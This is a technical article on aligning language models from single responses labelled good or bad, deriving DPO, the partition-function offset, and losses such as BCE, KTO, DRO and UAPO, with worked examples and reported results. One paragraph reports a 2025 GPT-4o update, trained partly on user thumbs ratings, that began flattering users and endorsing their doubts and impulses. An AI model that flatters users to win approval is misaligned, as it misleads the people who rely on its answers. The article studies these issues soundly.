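# Aligning language models by classifying single responses as good or bad

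## Labelled single responses and the log-ratio reward

After a language model has learned to continue text, alignment training adjusts it so that its answers better match what people want. The best-known methods learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A smaller family of methods learns from single answers, each labelled good or bad. These methods measure how much training has raised or lowered the model's probability for an answer. They treat that change as a reward and fit it to the labels with a classification loss or a closely related loss.

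### Thumbs and pairs

Chat services are the obvious source of such labels. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. Each rating produces a record containing a prompt, a response and a verdict. These records are unpaired data. In paired data, each record contains a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which is better. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that unpaired data is far cheaper. Paid raters generally make the comparisons, while users give single verdicts as they use a product. Comparisons also get harder as models improve, because the rater has to choose between two strong answers.

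*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), however, found that developers rarely rated the answers of a coding assistant inside Google, even though it showed both buttons with every answer. In nine weeks of logs, the 372 developers sampled produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. A large service can still gather many labels at that rate, but they cover only the answers that a few users chose to rate.

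Those moments are not a random sample. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a procedure for repeatedly improving a chat model in production, found that users often gave no rating when the model asked a clarifying question, and rated the concrete answer that came later. Thumbs-ups typically fell at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed between kinds of use, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model trained to predict thumbs could do well by recognising the kind of conversation rather than judging the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* used the predicted thumbs as an extra score for ranking sampled answers, and did not train the chat model directly to maximise them.

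OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal for reinforcement learning. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. It concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but still considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update included several other changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

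Paired data record which of two answers was better but not how good either was, so two excellent answers are recorded the same way as two terrible ones. Training therefore pushes down one answer even when both are good, and pushes up one even when both are bad. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) stress this conflict in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. Single labels record whether each answer is good or bad, but do not rank answers within either group.

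Jung and colleagues knew of no real-world benchmark with good-or-bad annotations. Researchers therefore often make unpaired data from other kinds of labels. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) split n pairs into 2n single examples and marked every preferred response desirable and every other one undesirable, an assumption they describe as naive. Jung and colleagues converted helpfulness ratings, counting a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down.

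### The objective and its optimum

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (word pieces). In this role researchers call the model a policy and write it π(y|x). The policy in training is π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The reference model π_ref is the frozen model from which training starts, usually one that has already learned from example answers. To measure how far a policy has moved from it, one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

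KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π

This is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. All logarithms here are natural ones.

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1.386) = 0.8. Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for a probabilistic forecast. It equals −log p, where p is the probability forecast for the outcome that occurred. If an event is forecast with probability 0.8, the penalty is 0.223 if it occurs and 1.609 if it does not.

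Suppose now that some function r(x, y) scores each response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to choose the policy that maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward responses on which the reward is unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring responses.

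The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Moving r inside the logarithm turns this into −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))]. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Its sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by that sum gives a proper policy:

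π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and β log Z(x) is the best score any policy can reach on that prompt.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. Their rewards are log 4 (about 1.386) and 0, and β = 1.

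| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.386 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.470 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.5 | 1 | |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.109 and a KL penalty of 0.193, so its score is 0.916, which is log 2.5. Always answering A gives a higher reward, 1.386, but the KL penalty is 0.693, which reduces the score to 0.693. Leaving the reference model unchanged also gives a score of 0.693.

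### Why the constant cancels in pairs

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore carries a reward function inside it, up to a constant for each prompt. For the model in training, the first term becomes the implicit reward:

r_θ(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The implicit reward is zero for every response when training starts and positive for a response that training has made more likely. Computing it requires two log-probabilities and no separate reward model. In the example, the true rewards are 1.386 and 0, while the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.470 and −0.916. Both implicit rewards are lower by 0.916 because they omit log Z.

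With pairs the shortfall does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and subtraction removes it. Putting π_θ in place of π* and applying cross-entropy to the recorded preference gives the DPO loss, named after the paper:

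L_DPO = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

In the example, the difference is 0.470 + 0.916 = 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 0.8, which is the preference probability that the true rewards imply. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight of β σ(r_θ(x, y_l) − r_θ(x, y_w)). If A is the preferred response, this weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.2 once the policy reaches π*.

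Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the cancellation loses no information that affects the optimal policy. Adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which π_ref exp(r/β) sums to one over responses.

The DPO loss only loosely constrains the level of each implicit reward. In a real model with countless possible responses, the log-ratios of both responses in a pair can fall while the gap between them widens. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) set out to correct this trend in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*.

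### Why it stays when there is one response

Now suppose the data contain response A with a thumbs-up but no second response to the same prompt. The constant then remains in the equation because there is nothing to subtract.

Ignoring the partition function makes the classifier's predictions wrong. In the same example, suppose a user gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(r), so that A earns one 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. If a classifier treats the implicit reward as the whole reward, then at the optimal policy it predicts σ(0.470) = 0.615 for A and σ(−0.916) = 0.286 for B. Both predictions are too low, and training to correct them pulls the model away from the optimum. The model cannot reach the right predictions either, because log-ratios of 1.386 and 0 would require probabilities of 2 and 0.5. These sum to 2.5, the value of the partition function, when a policy's probabilities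 must sum to one. The rewards are under no corresponding constraint.

The constant also changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a second prompt has two equally likely responses, each with reward log 4. Then Z = 4, the optimal policy is the reference model, and both log-ratios are zero. These responses have the same reward as A, but A's optimal log-ratio is 0.470. The correction is 0.916 on the first prompt and 1.386 on the second, so no single constant corrects both. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for KTO, their loss for unpaired labels. If KTO's reference point is held fixed, a prompt-specific shift in reward changes the value that the loss assigns to a response, even though preferences and the optimal policy stay the same.

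Computing Z(x) exactly is impractical because it is a sum over every response the model could write. Matrenok and colleagues show that Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model, but estimating this average can require far too many samples. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 responses, because the average depends almost entirely on rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, and no sample of practical size contains any. With only a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, Z(x) can't be estimated this way at all, because there is no reward function to score new responses.

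There are ways to keep the constant and still learn from single responses. Richemond and colleagues train a second function, V(x), to play the part of β log Z(x), and minimise the squared error

½ [r(x, y) − V(x) − r_θ(x, y)]²

With V = 0.916 in the example above, the errors for A and B are both zero at the optimal policy. Together, π* and the true constant are provably the only global minimum, provided that the data cover the same responses as the reference model does. The method accepts thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, with r = 1 for a thumbs-up. However, it requires learning a second function, V(x), and errors in V(x) can carry over into the policy.

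Matrenok and colleagues change the reward instead. They replace each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. When scores vary continuously, the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the partition function is β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so a response has to match or beat about 77% of the reference model's responses for its target log-ratio to be positive. Getting this exact partition function requires a scoring function, and estimating the quantiles takes several scored reference responses for each prompt.

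A record of one prompt, one response and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label includes neither a learned V(x) nor scored alternative responses. The reward that best explains the label still differs from the log-ratio reward that the model can express by β log Z(x), and methods for unpaired data differ in what they use in place of this term.

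## Classifying one response at a time

The most direct way to learn from single verdicts is to train the language model as a classifier. A good-or-bad classifier computes a number, the logit, and passes it through the sigmoid to get a probability. Here the logit is the implicit reward plus an offset c(x), which depends only on the prompt and takes the place of the missing β log Z(x):

P(good | x, y) = σ(r_θ(x, y) + c(x))

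The pointwise model classifies a response as good or bad by how much training has changed that response's probability, so it has no separate output for the classification. Teaching the classifier that a response is good therefore makes the language model more likely to write it.

### The loss and its gradient

Write p for the predicted probability of a good label. The BCE loss is −log p for a response labelled good and −log(1 − p) for one labelled bad. With the offset held fixed, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

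- β(1 − p) ∇log π_θ(y|x) for a good label, which raises the response's probability
- −βp ∇log π_θ(y|x) for a bad label, which lowers it

In both cases the weight is β times the probability that the classifier gave to the wrong label, so an example counts for less as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label. The table leaves out the common factor β. Its last column gives the corresponding weight in KTO, the earlier loss for unpaired labels, with its reference point set to zero.

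| Logit | P(good) | BCE weight, good label | BCE weight, bad label | KTO weight, either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The KTO weights are smaller because the loss uses the sigmoid rather than its logarithm, so the gradient is multiplied by a second sigmoid. Jung and colleagues point out that KTO therefore learns little from good responses that the model gives a low reward, while the BCE loss gives these examples the most weight. They recommend BCE for treating all examples equally. However, weighting such examples heavily is a drawback when labels are wrong. If a user accidentally presses thumbs-up on a poor answer, and the model has learned from other examples that such answers are poor, BCE continues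 to give the mistaken label almost full weight, while KTO gives it hardly any.

How soon the pull fades also depends on β. With β = 0.1 and no offset, a logit of 2 requires a log-ratio of 20, so the response must become about 485 million times more likely than it was under the reference model. For a 200-token response, this takes an average increase of only about 10% in the probability of each token.

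### The exact offset

Suppose again that users give a thumbs-up with probability σ(r), where r is the true reward. At the optimal policy, the true reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x), so the pointwise model predicts the labels correctly if

c(x) = β log Z(x)

In the two-response example, adding the offset of 0.916 to the optimal policy's implicit rewards gives logits of 1.386 and 0, which correspond to the correct thumbs-up rates of 80% and 50%.

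Without the offset, both predictions are too low at that policy, so training pushes the probabilities of both responses up, with average weights of 0.185 for A and 0.214 for B. Both can't rise, since they sum to one. B's rises and A's falls because the push on B is stronger and A already has most of the probability. If users rate the two equally often, training settles with A at about 0.68 instead of 0.8. The model still ranks A above B, but the difference between their implicit rewards is 0.74 instead of 1.386, so the model misses nearly half of what it could have learned from the labels about the two answers.

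One could try to learn a free offset for each prompt along with the policy. This works with many ratings of both A and B, because the two thumbs-up rates determine both the offset and the policy. It fails with ratings of A alone, because the optimal policy with an offset of 0.916 and the untouched reference model with an offset of 1.386 fit the 80% rate equally well.

### No policy can reward everything

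The rule that a policy's probabilities sum to one can be written as a constraint on its implicit rewards. Dividing r_θ by β and exponentiating gives back the ratio π_θ/π_ref, so the average over the reference model's responses is

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r_θ(x, y)/β) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

No policy can give every response a positive implicit reward, because every exponential would then exceed 1 and so would their average, which must equal 1. By the same argument, no policy can give every response a negative reward. In the example, the two exponentials are 1.6 and 0.4, and their average is 1. Jung and colleagues use the related fact that the plain average of r_θ over the reference model's responses equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy changes.

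The constraint also limits how many responses can have a high reward. Since the exponentials average 1, responses for which exp(r_θ/β) is at least k can make up no more than 1/k of the reference model's output. Without an offset, the classifier gives a response an 80% chance of being good only when r_θ = log 4. At β = 1, at most a quarter of the reference model's output can reach that level. At β = 0.1, the limit is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. The classifier therefore can't come close to describing a reference model that already writes mostly good answers, unless an offset raises its predictions.

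This limit is not directly visible in a log of single ratings. Any particular long response has a tiny probability under the reference model, so training can multiply that probability by a huge factor, and the trained model then classifies the logged response as good with high confidence. Because probabilities must sum to one, this increase lowers the probability of responses that nobody rated.

### Prompts where everything is good, or everything is bad

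In the earlier example, a prompt has two equally likely responses, A and B, which both have a reward of log 4 and so a thumbs-up rate of 80%. The reference model is already optimal for this prompt. But if the log contains many ratings of A and none of B, training with no offset and β = 1 eliminates B, although it is just as good. The classifier initially predicts a thumbs-up rate of 50% for A, which is below the actual 80%, so training raises A's probability. Even a policy that always answers A gives a prediction of only 66.7%, so training never stops pushing A's probability up.

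If responses A and B would each get a thumbs-up 20% of the time but only A is rated, training on those ratings lowers A's probability until its predicted thumbs-up rate is also 20%. B gets the remaining probability, even though it is just as bad.

| Prompt | Thumbs-up rate, A and B | β log Z(x) | A's final probability, no offset | A's final probability, exact offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 80% | 1.386 | 1 | 0.5 |
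| Both bad | 20% | −1.386 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With the exact offset, the classifier's first prediction matches the thumbs-up rate, and the pulls from good and bad labels cancel on average. They cancel only over many ratings, so a single thumbs-up on the first prompt still pulls A upward with a weight of 0.2.

If users rated A and B equally often in these two cases, the errors would cancel even without an offset. More generally, the errors cancel at the first step of training if the rated responses are a fair sample from the reference model. The offset then changes the weight of every response to a prompt by the same amount, and the average of ∇log π_θ over the model's own responses is zero because their total probability is always one. The errors no longer cancel once the policy has moved away from the model that produced the log. Richemond and colleagues make the same point about their learned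 value V(x). In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a prompt-dependent baseline only reduces noise, but with logged responses a wrong baseline biases the policy's gradient.

There is a further difficulty in what a thumbs-up means. Suppose a hard prompt has two equally likely responses whose rewards are both 3 lower than in the first example, at −1.614 and −3. The optimal policy is the same as before, 0.8 and 0.2, but β log Z(x) is now −2.084. Users who apply one standard to all prompts give these responses thumbs-ups 17% and 5% of the time. Other users may judge an answer by what one can reasonably expect on such a prompt. If their standard for the prompt is b(x), the probability of a good label is σ(r − b(x)) and the exact offset becomes

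c(x) = β log Z(x) − b(x)

If b(x) equals β log Z(x), the rates are 62% and 29% and the correct offset is zero. Dropping the offset therefore means assuming that people grade on a particular curve, with a standard between the average and the best reward among the reference model's responses. A smaller β puts that standard closer to the best. The log records the same thumbs-up under either kind of grading, so the correct offset can't be determined from the log.

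### Thumbs and scores cut at a threshold

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers turn feedback into training data, divides pointwise signals into binary verdicts and scalar scores. Many experiments on binary verdicts derive them by applying a threshold to scores. The resulting labels have the same form as verdicts given directly but different properties.

Suppose a rater's score is the true reward r plus random error, and a researcher marks a response good if the score exceeds a threshold t. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid σ, the probability of a good label is σ(r − t). The threshold then adds −t to the offset on every prompt, so a single constant can account for it. The researcher can also change t and see whether the results change. A user who presses a button also applies some threshold, but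 nobody knows what it is, and it can differ between users and between prompts.

Cutting the scores into two labels also discards information. When Jung and colleagues converted helpfulness ratings, a 3 and a 1 both became thumbs-downs, so the labels give no basis for training the classifier to prefer the 3. If the scores contain no random error, each response always falls on the same side of the cut, and its correct thumbs-up probability is exactly 0 or 1. No finite logit produces either value, so the loss gradient keeps driving the logit toward positive or negative infinity, with diminishing force, for as long as training lasts.

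### ULMA and imitation of good answers

ULMA (Unified Language Model Alignment), a 2023 method, starts from a pointwise version of DPO and connects it to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π_θ(y|x), so its gradient raises the log-probability of every example answer with a weight of 1. The pointwise loss instead weights good answers by β(1 − p), which depends on the prediction p. If this weight is fixed at 1, training on the good answers becomes supervised fine-tuning.

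*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ULMA as a single framework for human demonstrations and pointwise preferences, with a hybrid objective for positive and negative samples. A hybrid of this kind can use the imitation loss on good examples and the classification loss on bad ones:

- good: −log π_θ(y|x)
- bad: −log[1 − σ(r_θ(x, y) + β log Z(x))]

The first line no longer contains the offset, so an error in the offset affects only the bad examples. But the pull toward good answers never weakens and doesn't depend on the reference model. That suits carefully written demonstrations better than thumbs-ups, which users also give to merely adequate answers. Each example needs only one response and a label. ULMA's developers reported that it was effective on datasets with binary labels and on datasets with continuous ones. The partition function in the second line still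 needs an estimate or a substitute.

### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond and colleagues call their squared-error method Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). It learns V(x) in place of β log Z(x). If the loss is zero on every response, then π_θ equals π_ref exp(r/β) divided by exp(V/β). These probabilities must sum to one, so exp(V/β) must equal the partition function Z(x), which makes the solution unique.

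The policy gradient is weighted by β(r − V(x) − r_θ), which can change sign. A thumbs-up therefore raises a response's probability only until its implicit reward r_θ reaches r − V(x), and lowers it beyond that point. Under the BCE loss, a good label always raises the probability.

DRO also differs in treating the label itself as the reward, for instance 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Minimizing squared error fits the average label, so thumbs-up rates of 80% and 50% give rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. At β = 1, the best policy then gives A a probability of 0.574. Matching the pointwise model's 0.8 would require a β of about 0.22, so the same β allows different amounts of change under the two losses.

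The damage that an error in V(x) can do to the policy has a limit. When training fits the policy to a fixed V, Richemond and colleagues prove that

|log(π/π*)| ≤ (2/β) · max_y |(V_π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π(y|x)/π_data(y|x))|

where π is the resulting policy, V_π is the best value function for it, and π_data is the policy that wrote the logged responses. The bound is zero if V is right, and also if the data come from the trained policy itself. It becomes looser as β shrinks and as the policy moves away from the data.

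The uniqueness proof requires data that cover all of the reference model's responses, and a log with one response per prompt covers very few of them. With such a log, V(x) could match every recorded reward exactly, so the loss would be zero and the policy would never change. In practice, this doesn't happen because V is a neural network that has to give similar values to similar prompts.

Removing V means the method again needs at least two responses to the same prompt. For a given policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − r_θ over the logged responses to the prompt. Substituting it turns the loss into half the variance of r − r_θ among those responses, which can't be estimated without bias from a single response. Richemond and colleagues tried using the variance across a batch of different prompts instead. The result beat the starting model but did less well than the version with a learned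 V.

Their experiments used T5 models, an older family of Google language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. PaLM 2, another Google model, compared the answers and chose DRO's over KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. The researchers tried three values of β for KTO and used a default value for DRO, so KTO got more tuning. But KTO had less information to learn from. DRO used the numerical scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, while KTO received only whether each score was above the average of its batch. The same answer could therefore be desirable in one batch and undesirable in another. Part of DRO's lead may come from the scores rather than from V(x).

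A comparison between two versions of DRO is more informative about the offset. One version learned a single value for each batch, and the other learned separate values within it. After a shortened training run, the judge preferred the single-value version to the starting model 72.1% of the time and the separate-value version to the starting model 76.6% of the time. When the two versions were compared directly, it chose the one with separate values 54.9% of the time. Letting the offset vary helped, but most of the improvement over the starting model was achieved with a single value per batch. UltraFeedback can contain several responses to the same prompt, which makes V(x) easier to learn than it would be from ordinary user logs.

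### The utility anchor

A third way to set the offset is to learn the boundary between good and bad inside the classifier. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, give each prompt an imaginary response, the anchor, which good responses should beat and bad ones should lose to. They define the anchor's reward to include β log Z(x), so the constant cancels when one subtracts it from a real response's reward. What remains is a learned quantity a(x), and the loss of their method, UAPO, is

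L = −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − a(x)) − log σ(a(x) − r_θ(x, y_l))

Here a(x) = β log[u(π_θ(x))/u(π_ref(x))], where u is a linear function trained together with the policy, and a constant can be added. Each term contains only one response, so the loss is the BCE loss of the pointwise model with c(x) = −a(x), and either term can be used without the other. The cancellation follows from how the anchor is defined, so the difficulty of finding the right offset is now in learning a(x) from the labels.

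The loss allows unpaired data, but the experiments used either pairs or one preferred and three dispreferred responses per prompt, so the anchor always had examples from both sides of the boundary. The table shows the percentage of wins against a fixed baseline after training on pairs. AlpacaEval 2 covers general instructions and corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical problems.

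| Model | Test | DPO | KTO | UAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 13.4 | 17.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 41.2 | 34.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 68.8 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Arena-Hard | 58.4 | 53.8 | 58.8 |

UAPO performs about as well as DPO overall. It beats KTO on the two larger models but does worse than KTO on Mistral, where UAPO's Arena-Hard score is below the 12.9 the model scored before training. Wang and colleagues tried four responses per prompt only on Llama, where UAPO scored 44.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 43.3 and 30.1 for DPO.

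Wang and colleagues argue that the boundary has to depend on the prompt, and give two examples from a variant whose reward is the average log-probability per token, scaled by β, with no reference model. On a prompt about removing non-prime numbers from a list, the good response scored −9.875, the anchor −10.764 and the bad response −11.587. On a request to explain all machine learning algorithms, the scores were −11.346, −19.879 and −21.724, in the same order. The first prompt's anchor would misclassify the second prompt's good response, but a constant between −11.587 and −11.346 would classify all four responses correctly. Only a constant in that range works for both prompts, so the examples show how narrow the range can be but do not rule out a fixed boundary.

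## How the classification loss bounds the paired loss

Without the right offset, the pointwise classifier learns the wrong policy, but it still ranked A above B in the earlier example. Jung and colleagues explain why classification works by proving that the BCE loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same pairs, so a model with a small BCE loss must also have a small DPO loss.

### The theorem and its proof

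Take a prompt with a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l, and write r_w and r_l for their implicit rewards. The classifier treats y_w as a good example and y_l as a bad one. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), the two losses for this pair are

BCE = −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

DPO = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

To compare them, set a = r_w and b = −r_l, and use −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Then

BCE = log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b))] = log[1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)]

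DPO = log[1 + e^(−(a+b))]

The BCE line contains two extra terms, e^(−a) and e^(−b). Both are positive, so the BCE loss is larger. Jung and colleagues call their sum the error term. Subtracting one line from the other gives the exact gap:

BCE − DPO = log[1 + (e^(−a) + e^(−b)) / (1 + e^(−(a+b)))]

The inequality holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over a dataset of pairs. The average BCE loss splits into an average over preferred responses and an average over dispreferred ones. Neither average depends on how the responses were paired, so the theorem about pairs also applies to responses labeled individually.

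Subtracting the same number from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the theorem also holds after a reward shift. Jung and colleagues prove this for a constant shift, and the same argument covers an offset that varies between prompts. But the theorem holds for poor offsets as well as good ones, so it doesn't justify leaving out β log Z(x). For example, with rewards of 1 and −1, subtracting 10 from both gives a BCE loss of 9.0, which is still an upper bound on the DPO loss of 0.127.

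### How large the gap is

| r_w | r_l | DPO | BCE | Error term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.000 | 0.693 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.500 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 1.362 | 2.768 | 1.235 |
| −4 | −6 | 0.127 | 4.021 | 54.601 | 3.894 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.002 | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

Training starts at the first row. Jung and colleagues argue that the bound tightens from there, because training raises r_w and lowers r_l, which shrinks both parts of the error term. The absolute gap does fall, from 0.693 to 0.095 by the last row, but the ratio of BCE to DPO rises from 2 to 39. In the last row, BCE still weights each response's gradient by 0.047β, compared with 0.0025β for DPO, so a pair that has almost no effect under DPO still affects the classifier.

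The theorem also understates what a low BCE loss guarantees. For a fixed difference m = r_w − r_l, the error term is smallest when the two rewards are equal and opposite, so

BCE ≥ 2 log(1 + e^(−m/2))

The right-hand side is 1.386 when m = 0 and falls as m grows, so any pair whose BCE loss is below its starting value of 1.386 is in the correct order. The theorem alone guarantees this only when the BCE loss is below 0.693, because the DPO loss must then also be below 0.693, its starting value. Over a whole dataset, an average BCE loss below 1.386 guarantees only that the average difference is positive, so individual pairs can still be in the wrong order.

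### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound requires the averages over good and bad responses to cover the same prompts. Suppose that users rate only a good response on one prompt and only a bad response on another. The model gives the good response a reward of 3 and the bad one −3, so the BCE loss on these ratings is 0.097. But the first prompt may also have an unrated bad response with a reward of 5, and the second an unrated good response with a reward of −5. The model then ranks the bad response above the good one on both prompts, the DPO loss is 2.127 for each, and the bound fails. Jung and colleagues reweight the bad examples to correct for the difference between the prompts with good ratings and those with bad ratings.

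The averages over good and bad responses also need equal weight. If 90% of the labels are good and training averages over all examples, the bad responses get a weight of only 0.1, and the loss is guaranteed to exceed only a tenth of the DPO loss. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, 38.65% of the examples were thumbs-ups after the ratings were converted, and Jung and colleagues repeated these to balance the two sides.

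Even when both conditions hold, lowering the BCE loss does not always lower the DPO loss it bounds. For example, if training moves the rewards (r_w, r_l) from (−1, −3) to (0.5, −0.5), the BCE loss falls from 1.362 to 0.948, while the DPO loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313. This could not happen if the two rewards moved independently, because the BCE gradient always pushes r_w up and r_l down. But both rewards depend on the same parameters, so training on a good answer also raises the probability of similar bad answers. In this example, it raised the bad answer's reward by 2.5 and the good answer's by only 1.5.

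The two losses can also have different minima. In the running example, users give A a thumbs-up 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, and rate both equally often. If we draw one good and one bad rating at random and they are for different responses, the good rating is for A 80% of the time, so DPO on such pairs would give A a probability of 0.8. With β = 1, no offset and equal weight on the averages over good and bad ratings, BCE gives A about 0.76. The earlier figure of 0.68 came from counting every rating equally, when 65% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. Weighting the two averages equally reduces the correct offset from 0.916 to 0.297, so leaving it out does less harm.

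Much of the difference between the two losses comes from shifts that both responses share. In the table, the pairs (1, −1), (−1, −3) and (−4, −6) have the same DPO loss but very different BCE losses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a classifier of pairs and defines its accuracy as the share of pairs in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. All three pairs are correct by that measure, but the pointwise classifier labels both responses bad in the last two, so it is wrong about y_w.

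Penalising shared movement is useful because, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows, a model can satisfy the DPO loss trivially by driving the dispreferred response's probability toward zero. At rewards of −4 and −20, for example, the DPO loss is about one ten-millionth, although the preferred response has become less likely than it was in the reference model. The BCE loss is still 4.018, almost all of it from the preferred response. But BCE penalises movement away from zero, which is the right level only if the offset is right.

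In the limitations section of the version published in 2025, Jung and colleagues concede that minimising an upper bound "does not always equate to minimizing the original objective function". They warn that the gap could affect how well a model generalises and call for further study. They were more confident in their first version, where they claimed that the error term did not significantly affect training on real data. But in that version's experiments on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired dialogue responses, models trained with plain BCE did worse than models trained with DPO. The good and bad responses came from the same prompts, so mismatched prompts can't explain the result. Adding a reward shift improved the results considerably, which suggests that the gap does matter.

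### Splitting the DPO loss into two parts

An exact relation between the two losses is more informative than a bound. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, rewrite the DPO loss as one part that depends on the labels and another that does not. For a single pair, the split follows from the identity

−log σ(d) = −d/2 + log cosh(d/2) + log 2

where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, which equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. Applying it to both losses gives

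DPO = −½(r_w − r_l) + log cosh((r_w − r_l)/2) + log 2

BCE = −½(r_w − r_l) + log cosh(r_w/2) + log cosh(r_l/2) + 2 log 2

The first term is the same in both losses and is the only one that depends on which response won, so the labels affect both losses in the same way. Apart from a constant, the losses differ in that DPO restrains only the difference between the two rewards, while BCE pulls each reward separately toward zero.

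Guo and colleagues prove the general version for a prompt with many possible responses. Let y and y′ be independent draws from π_data, the policy that wrote the responses, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y. Each response gets a score equal to its chance of beating a random opponent, minus a half:

s(y) = average over y′ of p(y ≻ y′) − ½

These scores average zero. Up to a constant, half the average DPO loss is then

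−(average of s(y) r_θ(x, y)) + ½ (average of log cosh[(r_θ(x, y) − r_θ(x, y′))/2])

Guo and colleagues call the first part the optimizer and the second the regularizer. They write the log cosh term in an equivalent form, as the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(r_θ(x, y) − r_θ(x, y′)).

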